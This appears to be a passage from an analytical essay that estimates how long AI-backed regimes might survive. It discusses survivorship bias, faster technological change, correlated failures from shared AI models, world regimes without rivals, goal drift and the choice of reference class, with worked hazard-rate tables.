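Old institutions may have good prospects only because the frail ones failed early. A new regime hasn't been through that selection, so its prospects shouldn't be assumed to be as good. Suppose half of all new regimes are robust, with a yearly hazard of 1%, and half are frail, with a yearly hazard of 5%. If nobody can tell them apart at the founding, a new regime has an estimated hazard of 3% and a median remaining life of 28 years. Of the regimes that reach age 75, 95% are robust, and the median remaining life is 65 years. A forecast for a new regime based on the 75-year-old ones would be more than twice the correct figure.

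Once an old regime adopts AI, its age is harder to use as a predictor of its survival. The Chinese Communist Party has governed for 77 years, which is some evidence that it can keep its army loyal. If robots replaced most of the soldiers, we could infer little about the robots from that record. The party's experience with foreign rivals or bad harvests might still be relevant. An old regime's age therefore becomes weaker evidence mainly about the parts of its government that AI replaces.

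An AI-backed regime would also have an untested design. American communes that copied a well-established design were less likely to fail, but no AI-backed regime has lasted long enough to serve as a model.

A newcomer is therefore likely to have a shorter life than old survivors. Data that follow every regime from its founding need no correction, because they already include the early failures. And if states become more fragile over their first two centuries, as Scheffer and colleagues found, being young is an advantage.

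### Calendar years and the pace of change

Survival curves measure age in calendar years. This works for causes of failure such as droughts, which don't become more frequent when research speeds up, but less well for causes such as new weapons or ideologies. If those causes matter most, a regime's age should perhaps be measured by how much the world has changed since its founding.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The amount of AI research that companies can run grows about 25-fold a year, because their computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold and they can do about ten times as much with the same computing power. If AI research effort matched human effort and kept growing at anything like that rate, the combined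 effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

The empires Ciliberti studied had a hazard rate of 1 in 298 a year, or about 0.34%. If all of that risk is proportional to the pace of change, and change becomes ten times faster, the rate rises to about 3.4% a year and the median life falls from 207 years to about 21. The fall is smaller if only part of the risk depends on the pace of change.

| Share of the risk that follows the pace of change | Yearly hazard when change is ten times faster | Median life at that rate |
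|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34% | 207 years |
| 10% | 0.64% | 109 years |
| 50% | 1.8% | 38 years |
| All | 3.4% | 21 years |

Even a 10% share nearly halves the median. The table may also understate the danger, because people would not speed up along with technology. If everything accelerated equally, the same events would just happen sooner. Forethought instead compares the situation to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Rulers who decided that quickly would probably make more mistakes, although good AI advisers could prevent some of them.

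There is only weak historical evidence on whether faster change shortens reigns or the lifespans of regimes. *Survival and longevity of European rulers*, which covers the period from 1354 to the twentieth century, found that reigns became shorter in southern and western Europe but not in the north or in central and eastern Europe. In the west, rulers also came to the throne at older ages, which alone could have shortened their reigns. Among modern regimes, Djuve and colleagues found that breakdowns have been less frequent since 1995, even though technology has kept changing.

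Ciliberti also compared the growth of empires before and after AD 500 and found no significant difference. But his rescaled lifespans couldn't show whether later empires went through the same stages in fewer years.

The main reply is that a regime in control of technology might slow change down. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. A regime without rivals might not have to wait until there is little left to discover, because it could forbid research that threatened it. A regime with rivals would risk falling behind them if it did the same.

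Suppose change runs ten times faster for ten years, and all of a regime's risk of ending scales with it. The regime has a 71% chance of surviving the decade, the same as for an ordinary century. If change then returns to its old pace, the median life is about 117 years. If it drops to a tenth of its old pace, the median is almost 1,100 years. This suggests that faster change shortens a regime's expected life at first, but a regime that survives it may last much longer if change then slows.

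### Regimes that fail together

Past regimes sometimes failed together. Kemp notes that historians use 1177 BC as a rough date for the collapse of a network of Bronze Age states, although the process took decades. The monasteries and the communist regimes also fell in groups. AI could make joint failures more common if many governments relied on the same models or chip supplier.

The table compares three cases for ten regimes that each have a 5% chance of ending in a given year. In the middle case, one percentage point of each regime's risk comes from a shared flaw that would end all ten at once.

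| Causes of failure | All ten end in the same year | At least one ends in a given year | At least one lasts a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% | 5.8% |
| One-fifth shared | 1 in 100 | 34% | 5.5% |
| All shared | 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.6% |

Each regime's risk of collapse is the same in all three cases, so sharing a cause doesn't shorten a typical regime's life. But even a small shared risk makes simultaneous collapse about 100 billion times as likely. Someone who watched the ten regimes for a few decades could easily miss the shared risk, because in most years it has no effect.

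Experiments with language models suggest that AI systems do tend to fail together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies tended to be wrong about the same questions, with a correlation of 0.70 between their errors. The effective number of independent forecasters among N copies with correlation ρ is

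N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies this gives about 1.4. Adding more copies barely raises the number, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. As expected, the market of ten was no more accurate than a single copy.

Using models from four families, built by different developers, lowered the correlation only to 0.40, which makes ten models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar problem on a much larger scale. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so better AI may not solve the problem.

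The way regimes train their AI could increase the correlation. Begin and colleagues traced much of it to a training step that teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In one model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. A regime that trained its AI systems to prefer obedient answers might also make them more alike, although nobody has tested this.

These measurements depend a lot on what counts as independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models are forecasting the same outcomes, so some correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from different data. *The Subjectivity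 of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear, depending on the baseline and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

Wrong answers on a test are also weak evidence about whether a government would fall. A flaw in a shared model might stop the police in ten countries on the same day, or each government might have enough loyal officers to cope. Governments might still take the risk because each would be buying the best AI available, even if it ended up with the same weakness as its neighbours. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared method can look best to each person who adopts it while the resulting correlated failures leave everyone worse off.

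Shared causes also reduce what forecasters can learn from survival. If the formula carried over to regimes, fifty of them with a correlation of 0.40 would provide about as much evidence as 2.4 independent ones. Forecasters would then have to observe all fifty for about 18,000 years without a failure to establish a hazard rate low enough to give a regime an even chance of lasting 10,000 years. If the regimes were independent, they would need 860 years.

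### A world regime has no rivals and no precedents

Every regime in the historical record had neighbours or could acquire them. A regime that governed the whole world would face no foreign army, which suggests it would last longer. It is hard to say how much longer, because having no rivals could change the other risks too.

In Ciliberti's model of an empire's growth, a state expands by roughly 1% a year when nothing holds it back, and pressure from its neighbours offsets this. He argues that competition is also why old empires are no safer than young ones. If so, a constant hazard rate is not a reasonable assumption for a regime without rivals. Such a regime might become safer with age because nobody is learning how to defeat it. It might also become more fragile, because a government that can't lose a war can put off reforms for a very long time.

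Tokugawa Japan is a partial comparison for a world regime. It kept most foreigners out and faced no serious invasion for about two and a half centuries, but its government fell within 15 years of the arrival of American warships in 1853. Isolation may have weakened the regime, or it may have protected it for as long as it lasted. A world regime would face no threat from foreign powers, at least for a while. Hanson points out in a reply on Overcoming Bias that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so it could not last for ever.

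The regime could also split. If two regional governments each took control of part of the army, the world would again have separate powers that could conquer each other. A forecaster who sets the risk of conquest to zero is assuming that the regime never splits.

No past case can settle any of this, and a single regime would produce evidence slowly. Establishing an even chance of lasting 1,000 years requires 4,300 regime-years without a failure, which would take one regime 4,300 years to accumulate.

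### Lasting names and lasting goals

Datasets record when a state lost its independence, its form of government or its ruling family. Lock-in often concerns goals, which can change without any of these events, as the Catholic Church's position on religious freedom did. None of the main datasets records when a state gave up its founders' goals. Kemp also warns that the dates in MOROS don't follow a common definition of a state's end. Historians in different fields may use different definitions, often without stating them.

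Institutions probably change their goals more often than their names. Suppose a regime has the empires' hazard rate of 0.34% a year, plus a separate 1% chance each year of abandoning its founders' goals while keeping its name. The regime's median life is 207 years, but the median time until it either falls or abandons those goals is only 52 years. A forecast based on how long states last would therefore overestimate the duration of lock-in by a factor of about four.

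AI could also make goals more durable, because leaders who lived indefinitely would not be replaced by people with different goals. Forethought cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science usually advances as older scientists die, and suggests that morality may advance the same way. Leaders might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could weaken their faith or party loyalty. If AI cut the yearly chance of abandoning the goals from 1% to 0.1%, the median in the example would rise from 52 years to about 159.

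Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whom the Forethought essay quotes, call a feature of the world locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a society that could only alternate between two kinds of government would be locked in, even though its government kept changing. A list of end dates would record each change as a failure.

### Choosing the reference class

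An AI-backed regime could reasonably be compared with other autocracies or democracies, with states in general, or, if it wants to preserve a set of beliefs, with churches. The choice of reference class can change the forecast more than any other assumption.

| Reference class | Yearly hazard | Median life at that rate | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
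| Autocratic regimes | 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| American congregations | 1% | 69 years | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| Empires | 0.34% | 207 years | 71% | 3.5% |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 385 years | 84% | 17% |

Even the two religious classes differ by a factor of more than five. Someone arguing that an AI-backed regime would last could compare it to abbeys, and someone who doubts it could compare it to autocracies. Choosing the Catholic Church alone would be worse, since it comes to mind because it has survived. A fairer class would include every religious movement that began in the same period, most of which are now forgotten.

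The classes are open to dispute. Ciliberti discusses the historian Susan Reynolds's objection that the Roman, British and Mongol empires had little in common apart from the label. His definition requires a central power that rules one or more subordinate territories. An AI-backed regime that governed a single country might not count as an empire, so it is unclear why the 298-year average should apply to it.

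Lifespans in these classes end with different events, so averaging across the classes would not solve the problem. A forecaster should decide which event to forecast before looking at any lifespans. For the fall of the ruling group, autocracies are the obvious place to start. For the loss of independence, states or empires are better. For the end of the regime's goals, no suitable dataset exists, and the forecaster should say so.

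### Why start from past lifespans anyway

Even with this many broken assumptions, we still need the historical record, because an argument about causes needs a base rate to start from. If we knew that AI would halve the risk of a coup, we still couldn't estimate how long a regime would last without knowing how high the risk was before.

Ord considers the Lindy estimate a good starting point when there is little other information, and perhaps the best possible one if age is all that anyone knows. Other estimates may become more accurate as more evidence arrives. The rates for autocracies or states are likewise a first guess, and the question is how quickly new evidence should change it.

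How much the survival of AI-backed regimes should change a forecast depends on how closely they resemble past regimes. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 5% chance of a regime ending each year. One considers the resemblance close and gives the old record the weight of 100 endings in 2,000 regime-years. The other thinks the comparison is poor and gives it the weight of one ending in 20 regime-years. Ten AI-backed regimes then survive for ten years each, which adds 100 regime-years without an ending. The first forecaster's estimate falls to 100 in 2,100, or 4.8%, and the second's falls to 1 in 120, or 0.8%. If the ten regimes shared a model or a supplier, both estimates should fall less.

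Evidence about causes can arrive much sooner than evidence about lifespans. Suppose regimes normally face a coup attempt every ten years, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Over 100 regime-years we would expect ten attempts and one success. If AI made no difference, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no successful coups, so seeing none would be weak evidence of a change. But the chance of seeing at most one attempt would be only about 1 in 2,000, so that would be strong evidence that something had changed. The forecaster could then lower the part of the hazard rate that comes from coups without changing the rest.

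The broken assumptions call for different adjustments to the starting estimate.

| Assumption | How an AI-backed regime could break it | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has survived the same tests as old institutions | It is new, or AI has replaced the parts that had proved reliable | Shorter |
| A calendar year always carries the same risk | AI speeds up technological and social change | Shorter while change is fast, longer if the regime survives and change then slows |
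| Regimes fail separately | Many regimes use the same models or suppliers | No change for a typical regime, but they are far more likely to fall together |
| The regime has rivals | It governs the whole world | Longer as far as conquest is concerned, otherwise unknown |
| Survival means the same thing throughout | Its goals change under a lasting name, or AI preserves them | Shorter for goals if they drift, longer if AI holds them fixed |
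| The reference class is a fair choice | It resembles autocracies, states and churches in different ways | Longer or shorter, depending on the class |
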